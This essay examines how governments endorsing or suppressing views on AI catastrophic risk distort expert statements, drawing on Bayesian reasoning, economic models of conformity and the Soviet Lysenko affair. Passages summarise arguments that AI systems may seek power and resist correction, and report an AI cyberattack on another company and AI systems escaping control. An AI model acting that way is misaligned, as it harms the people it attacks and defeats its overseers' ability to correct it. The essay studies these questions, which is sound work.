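# What happens when governments officially endorse or suppress views on AI risk

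## What it means for a government to take a side on AI risk

Governments routinely answer scientific questions. A health ministry, for example, declares that smoking causes cancer, requires warnings on cigarette packets and funds research that assumes the link. An *official position* is an answer that a government states as its own and backs with some power, such as money, jobs, publication rules or law. A government *endorses* a claim when it adopts the claim as its official position, and *suppresses* a claim when it makes the claim, or the research behind it, difficult or impossible to publish.

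Experts have not settled whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, but since 2023 several governments have applied these powers to the question. The American stance has changed more than once. President Joe Biden issued an order on AI safety in October 2023. Donald Trump revoked it on returning to office in 2025, then signed a fuller order of his own in June 2026. Britain founded a public body to test AI models and later replaced "safety" with "security" in its name.

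### Policy, fact and speech

Whether to regulate AI is a policy choice, and a government can make it without deciding whether AI could kill everyone. Biden and Trump made opposite choices. In his *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* of AI, Biden made it federal policy that the technology must be "safe and secure" and called for standardized model evaluations, which test what an AI model can do or how safely it behaves. In his June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump refused to hold the industry back with "overly burdensome regulation". Yet he also wrote in it that advanced AI brings new national security considerations, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) described the order as treating AI as both a strategic asset and a means of attack.

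A government can also rule on the facts by declaring that AI risk is real or that it is not. An essay in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned in November 2026 that the risk is real. Trump had called it a "HOAX" in a post that September, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026).

People's views on how dangerous AI is often don't determine which policies they favour. The computer scientist Cal Newport thinks that superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, is a myth. But in *superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, he calls for intervention against the leading AI companies because he thinks their pursuit of it leads them into reckless experiments. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe but oppose a scenario in which the US government races to build advanced AI before anyone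 else while trying not to lose control of it. Someone can fully accept the warnings about AI's dangers and still favour that race.

A government can also restrict what researchers may say without stating any view of the risk. According to *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026), in June 2026 the administration told a small Commerce Department unit that evaluates AI models to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. The unit began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. An official could give that instruction while believing the models are harmless or so dangerous that nobody should read about them.

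A government that removes "safety" from an institute's title is not necessarily denying that AI could be catastrophic, because "AI safety" can mean much more than preventing catastrophe. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) argues that the field should include any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, so work on biased algorithms, misinformation and privacy belongs to it as much as work on AI that escapes control. The paper also finds that many researchers use the term more narrowly, for catastrophic risks from future systems. The change of name may still matter in practice because, as the paper points out, the boundaries of a field affect who gets money and who counts as an expert.

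### The instruments, from mildest to harshest

Governments can back a position on AI risk in several ways, which can be ranked by how much a researcher could lose by publishing the opposite view.

The mildest way for a government to take a side is for its leader to make a statement. Nobody lost a job or grant because of Trump's posts in September 2026, and a leader who merely disagrees with a scientific claim is not suppressing it. Officials may still infer from the statement which findings their superiors would like to see.

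A government goes further when it dictates the words its officials use. In the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), Trump directed federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reported that the instruction covers letters, websites, reports and policy documents, and that Trump called people who keep the old term "the enemy". The lawyer Jennifer Dickey noted that the legal definitions stay the same for now (Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*), so the new term applies to any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that humans set. Federal reports would now use the same term for a spam filter and for a machine that outthinks every human. The order leaves officials without a separate term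 for the technology that worried experts fear, though Trump did not use it to rule on the danger. Compliance is patchy. Giella found that half of the 12 Office of Science projects in one Energy Department announcement still had "AI" in their descriptions. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep the old term.

Funding conditions affect people outside government. In 1996, for example, the US Congress barred the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention from spending its injury-prevention money to promote gun control. Researchers can still say anything under such a condition, but they have to find other funding for what it rules out.

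When a government controls publication, research can be done without the public seeing it. The AI example is the halt to CAISSI's reports. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) adds that Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. Such a halt deprives outsiders of evidence that some models are harmless as well as evidence that others are dangerous.

In April 2026 the administration hired a director for the same unit and fired him within days. Nobody has tied the firing to a finding, so the example is weaker than it looks. *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Сизов, 2026) relays *The Washington Post*'s reporting that the administration pushed him out because he had worked at Anthropic, an AI company with which it was in dispute. The case does show that the director has little job protection.

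Criminal punishment is the most extreme way for a government to take a side. The Soviet state imprisoned geneticists and in 1948 banned their science in favour of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko's doctrine.

This ranking orders the instruments by their force, not by their effect. A prison sentence may silence a few hundred people, while a condition on grants can steer a whole discipline without its researchers noticing anything dramatic. Governments can use these instruments to support either side. A government convinced that AI threatens humanity could fund only studies that assume so, or dismiss an adviser who doubted it. Whichever side a government takes, the useful test is what happens to a person who publishes the opposite view.

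### What the claim is, and why experts disagree about it

The *catastrophic-risk claim* is the claim that advanced AI could cause mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. These are different outcomes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats literal extinction and the collapse of civilization as separate endpoints, but much of the debate does not. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) found that both worried and sceptical writers use "catastrophic", "existential" and "extreme" interchangeably. It also separates two routes to disaster. In one, people misuse AI or have an accident with it, and the leading worry is that AI helps someone make a deadly pathogen. In the other, AI systems pursue their own goals against human interests. A government that declares an AI takeover impossible has therefore taken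 no position on AI-assisted pathogens.

People who agree that AI "could" cause extinction still disagree about how likely that is. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman collects some recent estimates by AI researchers. By his account, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% without giving a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These are not estimates of the same quantity. Williams's figure, in particular, assumes that nobody acts, so he could consistently give a low figure for a world with strict rules.

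Supporters of the claim often point to a 2023 statement from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that the statement deserves to be taken seriously because many signatories lead their field and do not depend on the industry. That is a reasonable point, though the signatories endorsed making the risk a priority without estimating how likely extinction is.

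Barnett and Scher have recently argued that loss of control, probably ending in extinction, is the default outcome of building superintelligence soon. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley that has studied the problem since 2000. They argue that companies are openly trying to build systems that beat humans at most mental tasks, that many experts expect success within years, and that nobody understands well how these systems work or has a robust way to steer them. They also warn of misuse, war between great powers and a locked-in authoritarian regime.

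They mostly refer readers to earlier work for the reasoning behind the loss-of-control step. Swoboda and colleagues lay that reasoning out. People struggle to specify exactly what they want, as King Midas did when he wished for gold. An AI system has reason to stay switched on and gather resources, because both help it achieve its final goal, whatever that goal is. If it can also improve itself, it may soon become more capable than its makers. When they notice that something is wrong and try to correct the system, it resists, and by then it is better at planning than they are.

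In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad examines Joe Carlsmith's version of this argument, which has six premises: by 2070 it will be possible to build powerful AI agents; there will be strong incentives to do so; safe ones will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive; some unsafe ones will seek power over humans; this will grow until humanity is disempowered; and that would be an existential catastrophe. Thorstad disputes the premises about unsafe systems and power-seeking. He says that power may help an agent reach almost any goal, but it does not follow that the agent will pursue power, let alone to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

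Thorstad grants that AI systems end up with goals their makers did not intend. One agent, rewarded when few tomatoes looked dry to it, put a bucket over its head. But he argues that misalignment can also be harmless, as in an AI that likes green tea slightly too much, so defenders have to show that it will be enormous. He thinks neither the informal arguments nor the mathematical theorems on power-seeking do that. He expects errors like the tomato agent's to shrink as systems grow more capable. As an illustration, he told OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

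That last piece of evidence is thin. A chatbot that gives the right answer in conversation can state the moral reasons, but that is weaker evidence than acting on them with real tools and a task to finish. GPT-4o is also old by now. ABC News reported that in July 2026 OpenAI models carried out a cyberattack on another AI company, Hugging Face. One attack on a company is very far from the end of human control, so Thorstad's demand for a stronger argument stands, but the attack makes it harder to trust that greater competence will keep misbehaviour small.

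Thorstad concludes that the leading arguments leave a key premise unproven, which is narrower than denying the risk, and he says little about misuse or war. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) lists authors who object to treating the risk as one long chain of steps, since many separate paths could lead to catastrophe and blocking one leaves the others open. It also lists sceptics who argue that AI progress will not accelerate as predicted, or that shortages of computing power and physical limits will slow it.

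A popular objection, made by critics such as the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, is that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI does today. This objection is about the effects of such talk, so it could be correct even if the risk were real. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence for one part of it, that the talk drives investment in AI. They think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment. (Risto Uuk, one of the group, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on these risks.) A government could accept the objection and shift research money toward present harms without ruling on whether the catastrophic risk is real.

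### Four outcomes, and the evidence about them

Whichever side a government takes, its choice could affect research quality, dissent, company conduct and international talks. Research quality depends on whether scientists ask the important questions, use sound methods and publish the results whichever way they fall. Dissent can shrink without any official order when researchers avoid a topic, word or finding because they expect punishment, a habit known as *self-censorship*. Company conduct covers what AI developers do about testing, disclosure and the pace of their work. In international talks, a government's position could affect whether states share evidence and agree on limits. One of these areas may improve while another gets worse. For example, an official warning might push companies to test their models more carefully but also lead sceptical academics to keep quiet.

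Nobody has run a controlled experiment on the effects of a government's stance on AI risk, and it is hard to see how anyone could, since it would require assigning stances to countries at random and waiting years for results. Most of the evidence therefore comes from other sciences, and the rest comes from a short, eventful period of recent history.

Theory can work out how much evidence an expert's agreement provides when experts are penalized for disagreeing. It can show the direction of an effect and the conditions for it, but seldom the size. Historical cases are useful because later science has often settled who was right, so researchers can trace how an official error caused harm or how a sound warning got through. But these cases are a biased sample, because historians write much more about disasters than about governments that quietly endorsed correct claims.

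Statistical studies come closer to measuring the effect. The best are *natural experiments*, in which researchers use an outside event, such as a sudden change of law, to compare the people or fields it affected with similar ones it did not. It is uncertain whether their results apply to AI, because companies do so much of the important AI research and do not depend on government grants. Surveys can reveal self-censorship that does not show in the published record, although the most frightened scientists may be the least likely to answer. Experiments on public trust can establish cause clearly, since the experimenter decides who reads which official message, but they measure how readers react within minutes, which is quite different from how researchers behave over a career.

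The AI record from 2023 to 2026 is the only direct evidence on the subject, and conclusions about company conduct and international talks have to rely heavily on it. But so much changed at once that causes are hard to separate. ABC News reported that Trump asked AI companies for a voluntary safety pact in September 2026 after alarming accounts of AI systems escaping their makers' control. If the companies now behave more carefully, the reason may be the pact, the incidents, or their fear of lawsuits.

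## How official pressure changes what expert statements are worth

Most people who want to know whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe cannot test a leading AI model or check the technical arguments, so they rely on specialists, as ministers do. When a government takes a side, it can change what specialists say even if their views stay the same.

In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that even a popular government should not prescribe opinions to the public. A silenced opinion may be true, and whoever silences it assumes that they cannot be wrong. It may be false but contain some truth that the accepted view lacks. Even if it is wholly false, people who never hear it forget why they reject it and hold the accepted view as a prejudice. Mill also anticipated the reply that a government can restrict an opinion for doing harm, whether or not it is true. He answered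 that how much harm an opinion does is as open to dispute as the opinion itself. Governments on either side of the AI question could be tempted to argue from harm, since one can claim that warnings scare off investment and another that reassurance leads to deaths.

Mill wrote about opinions that disappear. Official pressure also lowers the value of the opinions people still express, and simple arithmetic shows by how much.

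### The arithmetic of a pressured statement

Suppose an honest expert judges correctly four times in five whether AI is dangerous. She says "safe" with probability 0.2 if the danger is real and 0.8 if it is not. A statement's *likelihood ratio* is its probability if the danger is real divided by its probability if it is not, so her "safe" has a ratio of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. A listener multiplies his odds of danger by this ratio. If he began at even odds, her "safe" brings him to 1 to 4, a 20% chance of danger. Her "dangerous" has a ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4 and would take him to 80%. A ratio of 1 would not change his odds.

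Now a government declares AI safe, and half of all experts repeat this regardless of what they believe (a *conformity rate* of 0.5). If the danger is real, all the conformists and a fifth of the honest experts say "safe", which is 0.6 of all experts. If the danger is not real, the share is 0.9. The ratio for "safe" has risen from 0.25 to 0.67 (0.6/0.9), much closer to 1, the value at which a statement is no evidence either way. Only honest experts still say "dangerous". Their share is 0.4 of all experts if the danger is real and 0.1 if it is not, so the ratio for "dangerous" is still 4.

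The difference grows quickly with the number of experts. If ten honest experts whose errors are independent all say "safe", their statements multiply the odds of danger by about 0.000001. Ten such statements from the pressured field multiply them by about 0.017. A listener who began at even odds should then put the chance of danger at about one in a million with the honest experts, but about one in 60 with the pressured ones. It takes between three and four pressured statements to shift the odds as much as one honest statement.

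If the government instead declares AI dangerous and half of the experts repeat that, the likelihood ratio for a statement of "dangerous" falls from 4 to 1.5 (0.9/0.6), while the ratio for "safe" stays at 0.25. Ten statements of "dangerous" then multiply the odds that AI is dangerous by about 58, rather than about a million.

| What the experts do | Ratio of "safe" | Ratio of "dangerous" |
|---|---|---|
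| All speak honestly | 0.25 | 4 |
| Half repeat an official "safe" | 0.67 | 4 |
| Half repeat an official "dangerous" | 0.25 | 1.5 |

Pressure therefore makes agreement with the official view weaker evidence, whichever view that is. It can even reverse what a vote implies. Suppose seven experts in ten say "safe" and three say "dangerous". If all ten are honest, the vote favours "safe" by 256 to 1. If half the field repeats an official "safe", the same vote favours "dangerous" by almost 4 to 1, because three dissenters in ten is far more than a pressured field would produce if AI were safe.

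A government that pressures experts to support its position weakens the evidence for that position. Suppose a minister initially puts the chance of catastrophe from AI at 50% and will leave AI companies alone only if it is below 5%. If five honest experts say AI is safe, the minister's estimate falls to 0.1%. If the experts were pressured to say so and the minister takes that into account, the estimate falls only to about 12%, and the minister would have to intervene.

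### Why experts repeat an answer they doubt

The conformity rate of one half is an assumption, and surveys of government scientists are a better guide to real rates of self-censorship. Theory can explain why the rate is above zero and what raises or lowers it.

In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) modeled people living under a government they may privately dislike. Each person weighs two things when choosing a public position. One is reputation, the rewards and punishments for holding a position, which grow as more people hold it. The other is integrity, because misrepresenting oneself is unpleasant, and more so the further the public position is from the private one. People in the model ignore the effect of their own statement on the country, since one voice hardly matters. Scientists deciding whether to sign a letter about AI are in much the same situation. One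 signature is unlikely to change policy, but the signatory might lose a grant.

Kuran calls the result *preference falsification*, meaning that people publicly state a view they would not support in a secret ballot. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, later used a separate term, *knowledge falsification*, for misstating factual beliefs. The newer term fits AI experts better, though the older one can cover both. Their example involves pressure toward alarm. At Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State with buried chemical waste, officials could endorse reports of a huge threat to residents while knowing of data that made the reports suspect.

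Kuran and Sunstein also describe how such pressure reinforces itself. A senior official exerts more pressure than a clerk because he has more favours to give or refuse. People with doubts keep quiet, partly to avoid explaining themselves at length. Some even criticize a dissenter they privately agree with, which makes dissent harder for everyone else. The conformity rate can therefore keep rising after the government has stopped pushing. It can also vary with the audience. Kuran and Sunstein imagine a graduate student who plays down a toxic spill in front of sceptical advisers, then exaggerates it in front of reporters looking for an incompetent scientist to expose.

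Public support can collapse suddenly when people have been hiding their real views. Suppose ten researchers all doubt the official answer. One would speak up alone, another would speak if one colleague had, another if two had, and so on up to nine. Once the first speaks, all ten eventually do. Now suppose the researcher who needed one companion loses some job security and needs two. The first still speaks, but nobody follows. Outsiders see nine experts who appear to support the official answer and dismiss the tenth as a crank, even though the private views are the same as before. Kuran used this logic to explain why revolutions surprise even well-informed observers. In September 1977 a CIA study judged the Shah of Iran to be very secure, and he went into exile 16 months later.

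Researchers in a field could appear to abruptly change their minds about AI after an election. The new consensus would reflect a change in which views are penalized, and it would be a mistake to treat it as a discovery.

### Advisers who protect their reputation

Experts may also shade their advice without fearing punishment. In *Self-Censorship in Public Discourse*, the economist Glenn Loury argued that the people most loyal to a community's values usually care most about staying in good standing, and that the community shuts out those who offend its values. Listeners can therefore reasonably infer that someone who offends anyway is probably less loyal than most. Morris (2001) modeled this reasoning as a game in *Political Correctness*.

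A decision maker has to choose a policy without knowing the facts, and his adviser has imperfect evidence about them. She may be honest and share his goals, or she may be biased and push for one policy regardless of the evidence. He cannot tell which. He acts on her advice, learns the truth and revises his opinion of her. Later he consults her again on a new question.

Suppose a minister thinks there is an even chance that his adviser is an alarmist who would say "dangerous" whatever the evidence. Suppose too that honest advisers say what they believe and are right 80% of the time. Under Morris's formulas, if the adviser says "safe", the minister's confidence in her honesty rises from 50% to 100%, because an alarmist would never say that. If she says "dangerous" and is right, his confidence falls to 44%, because every alarmist would have given the same answer. If she says "dangerous" and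 is wrong, it falls to 17%.

An honest adviser with evidence of danger now has a reason to say "safe", which is to keep the minister listening when later decisions come up. Morris proves that if she cares enough about those later decisions, her advice conveys no information. The minister realizes that honest advisers would say "safe" whatever their evidence, so he learns nothing from the word, and alarmists gain nothing by saying anything else. Both the minister and the adviser end up worse off, even though Morris's adviser wants good policy as much as he does and isn't driven by vanity or fear of losing her job.

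Which answer hurts an adviser depends on the bias a minister is looking for. If he suspects advisers of working for the AI industry, answering "safe" will hurt her. An official position can therefore have some of its effect before anyone enforces it, because experts learn from it which bias their superiors are watching for.

In Morris's model, advisers' concern for their reputations can also help the decision maker. Biased advisers sometimes tone down their advice to look honest, and the decision maker learns over time whom to trust. Whether these benefits outweigh the loss of honest advice depends on the model's parameters. Advisers are also more likely to be honest when the present decision matters much more than later ones. An adviser who believes that the next decision could kill everyone has little reason to protect her reputation. An adviser with an early, ambiguous warning has much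 more reason to protect hers, so official pressure probably silences that kind of warning most easily.

The result also depends on the adviser being unable to prove what she saw. If she can prove it afterwards, concern for her reputation pushes her toward honesty. A repeatable model evaluation should therefore withstand pressure better than a forecast about superintelligence. But an evaluation helps only if she can publish it, and the June 2026 halt to CAISSI's public reports removed that option for its staff.

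### Copying without pressure

Experts can agree too much even when nobody threatens them. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed how people can reasonably ignore their own evidence and copy those who chose before them, a pattern it called an *informational cascade*. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) explains it with an example of three people who choose in turn.

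Suppose experts take turns calling AI safe or dangerous. Each has private evidence that points the right way 80% of the time, and each can see the earlier verdicts but not the evidence behind them. Ann goes first and follows her own evidence, so Bob can work out from her verdict what it was. If his evidence agrees with hers, he gives the same verdict. If it conflicts, the two pieces cancel out and, in the 1992 version of this model, he tosses a coin. If Ann and Bob have both said "safe", Carol should say "safe" even when her own evidence points to danger, because their verdicts outweigh it. Everyone after her knows that she would have said "safe" in either case, so they learn nothing from her verdict and also say "safe" whatever their own evidence.

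Under the 1992 formulas, a long line of such people has a one in seven chance of settling on the wrong verdict, even though each person is honest and 80% accurate. If they could all see one another's evidence, a long enough line would almost certainly reach the right verdict.

Governments often speak early and have better access to information than outsiders, so their views can easily start a cascade, in which people copy earlier judgements instead of using their own. In the 1992 model, if the first person to decide is even slightly better informed than the rest, the second defers and everyone else follows. Everyone from the third person on would be better off if the first were slightly less accurate, because the second would then use their own judgement and give the others new information. An early, imprecise public announcement can also leave some people worse off. A sincere official view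 on AI risk could therefore do harm even without penalties for disagreeing, if the government publishes its verdict but not its evidence.

Public evidence can repair the damage later. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated the effect of occasionally releasing small pieces of new evidence to the public when each person's private evidence is 75% accurate. With no releases, the thousandth person is in the correct cascade 81% of the time. This rises to 86% with an average of one release per thousand people, and to 98% with ten. Cascades break easily because they rest on the evidence of the first few people, however many have joined since. Conformity under penalties, by contrast, usually becomes harder to break as more people join, and in Kuran's model it collapses only when enough people are close to switching.

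In practice the two kinds of conformity mix. Experts who fear a penalty repeat the official answer, and younger colleagues who don't know about this fear take their statements as evidence and come to believe the answer. Removing the penalty after that would not bring back the lost opinions, because the younger experts have no hidden view to reveal.

### Which questions get studied

An official position can also affect what experts investigate. In *The Republic of Science*, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) compared science to a group assembling a huge jigsaw puzzle. Helpers who divide up the pieces and work apart get almost nowhere, but those who work in sight of one another can respond to each piece that someone else fits. A single authority directing them all would cut the group's effectiveness to that of one person, because nobody knows in advance where the next piece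 will go. In January 1945, Polanyi and the philosopher Bertrand Russell were asked on the BBC's Brains Trust programme about possible technical uses of the theory of relativity, and neither could think of any, although the first atomic bomb exploded a few months later.

On this argument, a government that funded only work that assumes AI will escape control, or only work that assumes it will not, would lose discoveries that neither side expected. But Polanyi admitted that scientists enforce conformity without any help from the state. In 1947 the physicist Lord Rayleigh published simple experiments with a startling result about hydrogen atoms. Physicists could find no fault in them but ignored them because the result seemed implausible. Polanyi thought they had missed nothing. He accepted that scientists have authority over one another, but not that anyone should impose it from above.

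This distinction is harder to apply to AI. Polanyi explicitly set aside industrial and government laboratories, where a great deal of AI research happens. He also thought scientists could coordinate only because they see one another's work, which AI companies often keep hidden. Hartl (2012), in *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science*, takes his warnings about economic influence on science seriously but favors a more moderate version of his main conclusions.

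### Where the simple arithmetic fails

The worked example assumes that listeners know the conformity rate. A listener who wrongly believes that everyone is honest will treat ten pressured statements of "safe" as evidence of a million to one against the danger, when the true figure is about 58 to 1. A listener can also be too suspicious of an honest field. If they think there is a one in ten chance that the field is under pressure, with half its members conforming, ten experts saying "safe" will count for only about 220 to 1. A few confirmed cases of pressure could therefore discredit a whole field, including the members whom nobody pressured.

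Experts also share errors. If all ten rely on the same test, their ten honest statements are worth only as much as one, with a ratio of 0.25. Pressure does little harm in that case, because if the test had pointed to danger, at least one of the ten would very probably have said so. It does the most harm when many people hold separate pieces of evidence. But if the experts share the pressure, their unanimous statements can be nearly worthless, however good their separate evidence is. If all ten work for one agency, and there is an even chance that a single order has bound them all, their unanimous "safe" has a ratio of about 0.9.

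Dissent can also lose some of its value as evidence, because some people gain attention, donations or a reputation for courage from it. Suppose that half of all experts repeat the official "safe", a tenth say "dangerous" whatever they believe, and the rest are honest. The likelihood ratio of "dangerous" then falls from 4 to about 2.3. A few insincere dissenters can lower it this much because few honest experts say "dangerous" when the danger is not real. In Kuran's model, people with the strongest private views hold out longest. Their views may come from strong evidence, which would make their dissent worth more than the example implies, or from temperament, which would make it worth less.

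### The case for official positions

Official positions also have advantages that the arithmetic leaves out. They can help when a problem requires many people to act at once and each may hesitate until the others move. An AI company might accept a costly safety test if it expected its rivals to do the same, and a government can create that expectation by announcing a shared view of the danger with a rule attached. A government can also start an overdue debate. Kuran and Sunstein worry mostly about needless scares, but they accept that campaigns about risks often do good by overcoming public apathy and drawing attention to problems that people rarely discuss. They want better-insulated civil servants and an accessible public database of scientific findings on risks, so that people depend less on rumour.

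A government can also pay for research that others neglect, though Polanyi doubted that officials could identify it. In 1945 a British grants committee asked the Royal Society, the national academy of science, to list neglected subjects. Polanyi helped compile the chemistry list, which he found vague and trivial. The exercise ended a year later with recommendations that had almost no effect on the universities, so it is weak evidence against funding. But it does suggest that scientists struggle to agree on what their field is missing. Neglected research on AI catastrophes may be easier to identify, because companies have a clear commercial reason to study what sells before what might go wrong.

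The strongest argument is for protecting people who warn of danger, since AI companies can also pressure their staff to stay quiet. Suppose that half of all experts say "safe" because their employers want them to, and that a law protecting them cuts this share to a tenth. Ten statements of "safe" would then be evidence of about 46,000 to 1 against danger, up from about 58 to 1. People who think AI is safe therefore have as much reason to want such a law as people who fear AI, and a government can pass it without endorsing either view. A government can also fund neglected research without declaring what it will find, and require precautions against a 5% risk without telling anyone that the risk is real. Governments can therefore get much of the benefit of official positions without putting pressure on experts.

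An official position probably does more good than harm when a problem needs many people to act together, most of the evidence is already public, and the government doesn't threaten its critics' jobs or grants. Endorsing a view can also make experts more honest for a while if they had been under pressure to reject it, as long as those who disagree don't become afraid to speak instead. The harm is likely to outweigh the good when the question is still open, the evidence consists of private judgements scattered among many people, and a single body controls their careers or their right to publish.

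Testers can measure and publish how much a model helps someone who wants to make a pathogen, so official pressure should distort what experts say about that risk less, as long as testers remain free to publish. Whether future systems would seek power over humans is much more a matter of judgement. Thorstad finds the leading arguments for power-seeking unproven, while Barnett and Scher think loss of control is the default outcome. An official answer would probably distort the debate about power-seeking much more.

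Policy reversals can help readers tell honest experts from conformists. If an expert called AI safe both under a government that wanted to hear it and under one that did not, her statement has the full honest ratio of 0.25, because a conformist would have switched. Likewise, a statement that AI is dangerous has a ratio of 4 if the expert made it under both governments. If an expert changed sides with the government, the statement has a ratio of 1 unless new evidence explains the change, as it sometimes will in a field that moves as fast as AI.

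## Historical cases where states imposed a scientific doctrine by force

In the last section's worked example, half of the experts repeat the official answer and the rest still speak freely. Several twentieth-century governments applied much more pressure, using force that ruined some scientific fields and barely affected others. The Soviet campaign against genetics is the best-known case and probably the most destructive.

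### How Lysenko rose

In the 1920s the Soviet state funded genetics generously. The botanist Nikolai Vavilov collected seeds in about 50 countries, hoping to end hunger by breeding better crops from them. By 1925 he had 400 research stations with around 20,000 workers, according to *Human genetics in troubled times and places*.

Trofim Lysenko came from a Ukrainian peasant family, learned to read at 13 and had no university background, as Rispoli (2014) recounts in *The Role of Isaak Prezent in the Rise and Fall of Lysenkoism*. He worked on *vernalization*, chilling the seeds of winter crops so that farmers can sow them in spring. Botanists had known the technique since the nineteenth century and had never seen it raise yields. Lysenko claimed that it would raise them greatly and that plants would pass the change on to their offspring, which geneticists already knew to be false.

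In November 1929 four specialists called vernalization promising but advised thorough testing before farmers adopted it. The government ordered its use in 1931 anyway. *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019) attributes the hurry to a food crisis. Stalin had forced the peasants onto collective farms, harvests had collapsed, and about six million people died in the famine of 1932–33. Geneticists said they needed four or five years to produce new varieties, while Lysenko said he could do it in two or three.

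Scientists helped Lysenko at first. In 1933 Isaak Prezent, a Marxist philosopher of biology, asked leading experts whether Lysenko deserved a prize. Vavilov replied that vernalization was the major achievement of recent decades in plant physiology. Rispoli adds that denying the existence of genes was less absurd then than it sounds now, because nobody yet understood the role or structure of DNA.

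By 1935 vernalization was failing because it took too much labour and fewer of the treated seeds germinated. Lysenko blamed enemies for this, which suited Stalin, who was beginning his purges. With Prezent's help he built a doctrine that rejected genes and held that breeders could "retrain" plants by changing their surroundings. He called it Michurinism after Ivan Michurin, a popular fruit breeder who had just died. Between 1936 and 1938 the state shot 12 of the 52 members of the Lenin Academy of Agricultural Sciences, and in 1938 Lysenko became its president. The next year he and Prezent complained to the head of the government that Vavilov and other geneticists were trying to make the country look as if it persecuted science. The police arrested Vavilov in 1940, and he died of starvation in prison in early 1943.

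Genetics survived him for a few years. Universities still taught it, and biologists criticized Lysenko in public until 1948.

### The session of August 1948

Lysenko nearly lost the Communist Party's backing in April 1948, when Yuri Zhdanov, who ran its science section, attacked him before party officials for suppressing other approaches, according to Siegelbaum's *Lysenkoism in Biology*. Lysenko complained to Stalin and offered to resign. He had written to Stalin the previous October that Western genetics served eugenics and racism, the kind of argument from harm that Mill distrusted. He had also promised wheat yields of 15,000 kilograms per hectare, when ordinary fields gave 700 to 800 and the best gave 2,000. Stalin backed him, and Zhdanov had to write a letter of repentance.

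*August 1948 Session of VASKhNIL*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, describes how Lysenko prepared the meeting. He had Stalin sign a list of 35 new members of the Lenin Academy, bypassing the usual elections. Many of his opponents received no notice of the meeting, nor did Nikolai's brother, the physicist Sergei Vavilov, who was president of the separate and more prestigious Academy of Sciences.

Stalin also edited the main speech. Lysenko's draft said that all science belongs to a social class and set "bourgeois" biology against Marxist biology. Stalin cut a section called "The foundations of bourgeois biology are false" and changed "bourgeois" science to "reactionary" science, because he did not accept that science has a class. According to *Stalin och Lysenko* (Medvedev, 2003), Lysenko and the senior party official Georgy Malenkov came to the Kremlin for Stalin's final approval on the night of 27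 July, four days before the session opened.

About 700 people attended the 1948 session of the Lenin Academy of Agricultural Sciences, and eight of the 56 speakers defended genetics. One of them, Joseph Rapoport, said that biology was close to understanding what genes are. He was right, and DNA's double helix was discovered five years later. In his closing remarks, Lysenko announced that the party's Central Committee "has examined my report and approved it". The official transcript, *Lysenko on the Situation in Biological Science* (1948), records that everyone rose to applaud.

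Three of the eight recanted at once and four more did so later. Rapoport refused, and the party expelled him. He did not return to science for ten years. Another of the eight, Anton Zhebrak, wrote in the newspaper *Pravda* that he had defended his views for as long as the party recognized both schools, but that as a party member he could not hold them now that the Central Committee had called them wrong. He mentioned no new evidence about heredity, so his recantation is not evidence about whether his earlier views were correct.

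### What the ban destroyed

On 23 August the minister of higher education ordered universities to dismiss everyone who had actively fought Lysenko's doctrine. Officials withdrew textbooks and destroyed them, along with the mutant strains geneticists had bred for research. Prezent took over the biology faculty in Moscow and a department in Leningrad. Sergei Chetverikov, who led a genetics department in Gorky, resigned because he could not give up genetics. Borinskaya and colleagues name three scientists who killed themselves.

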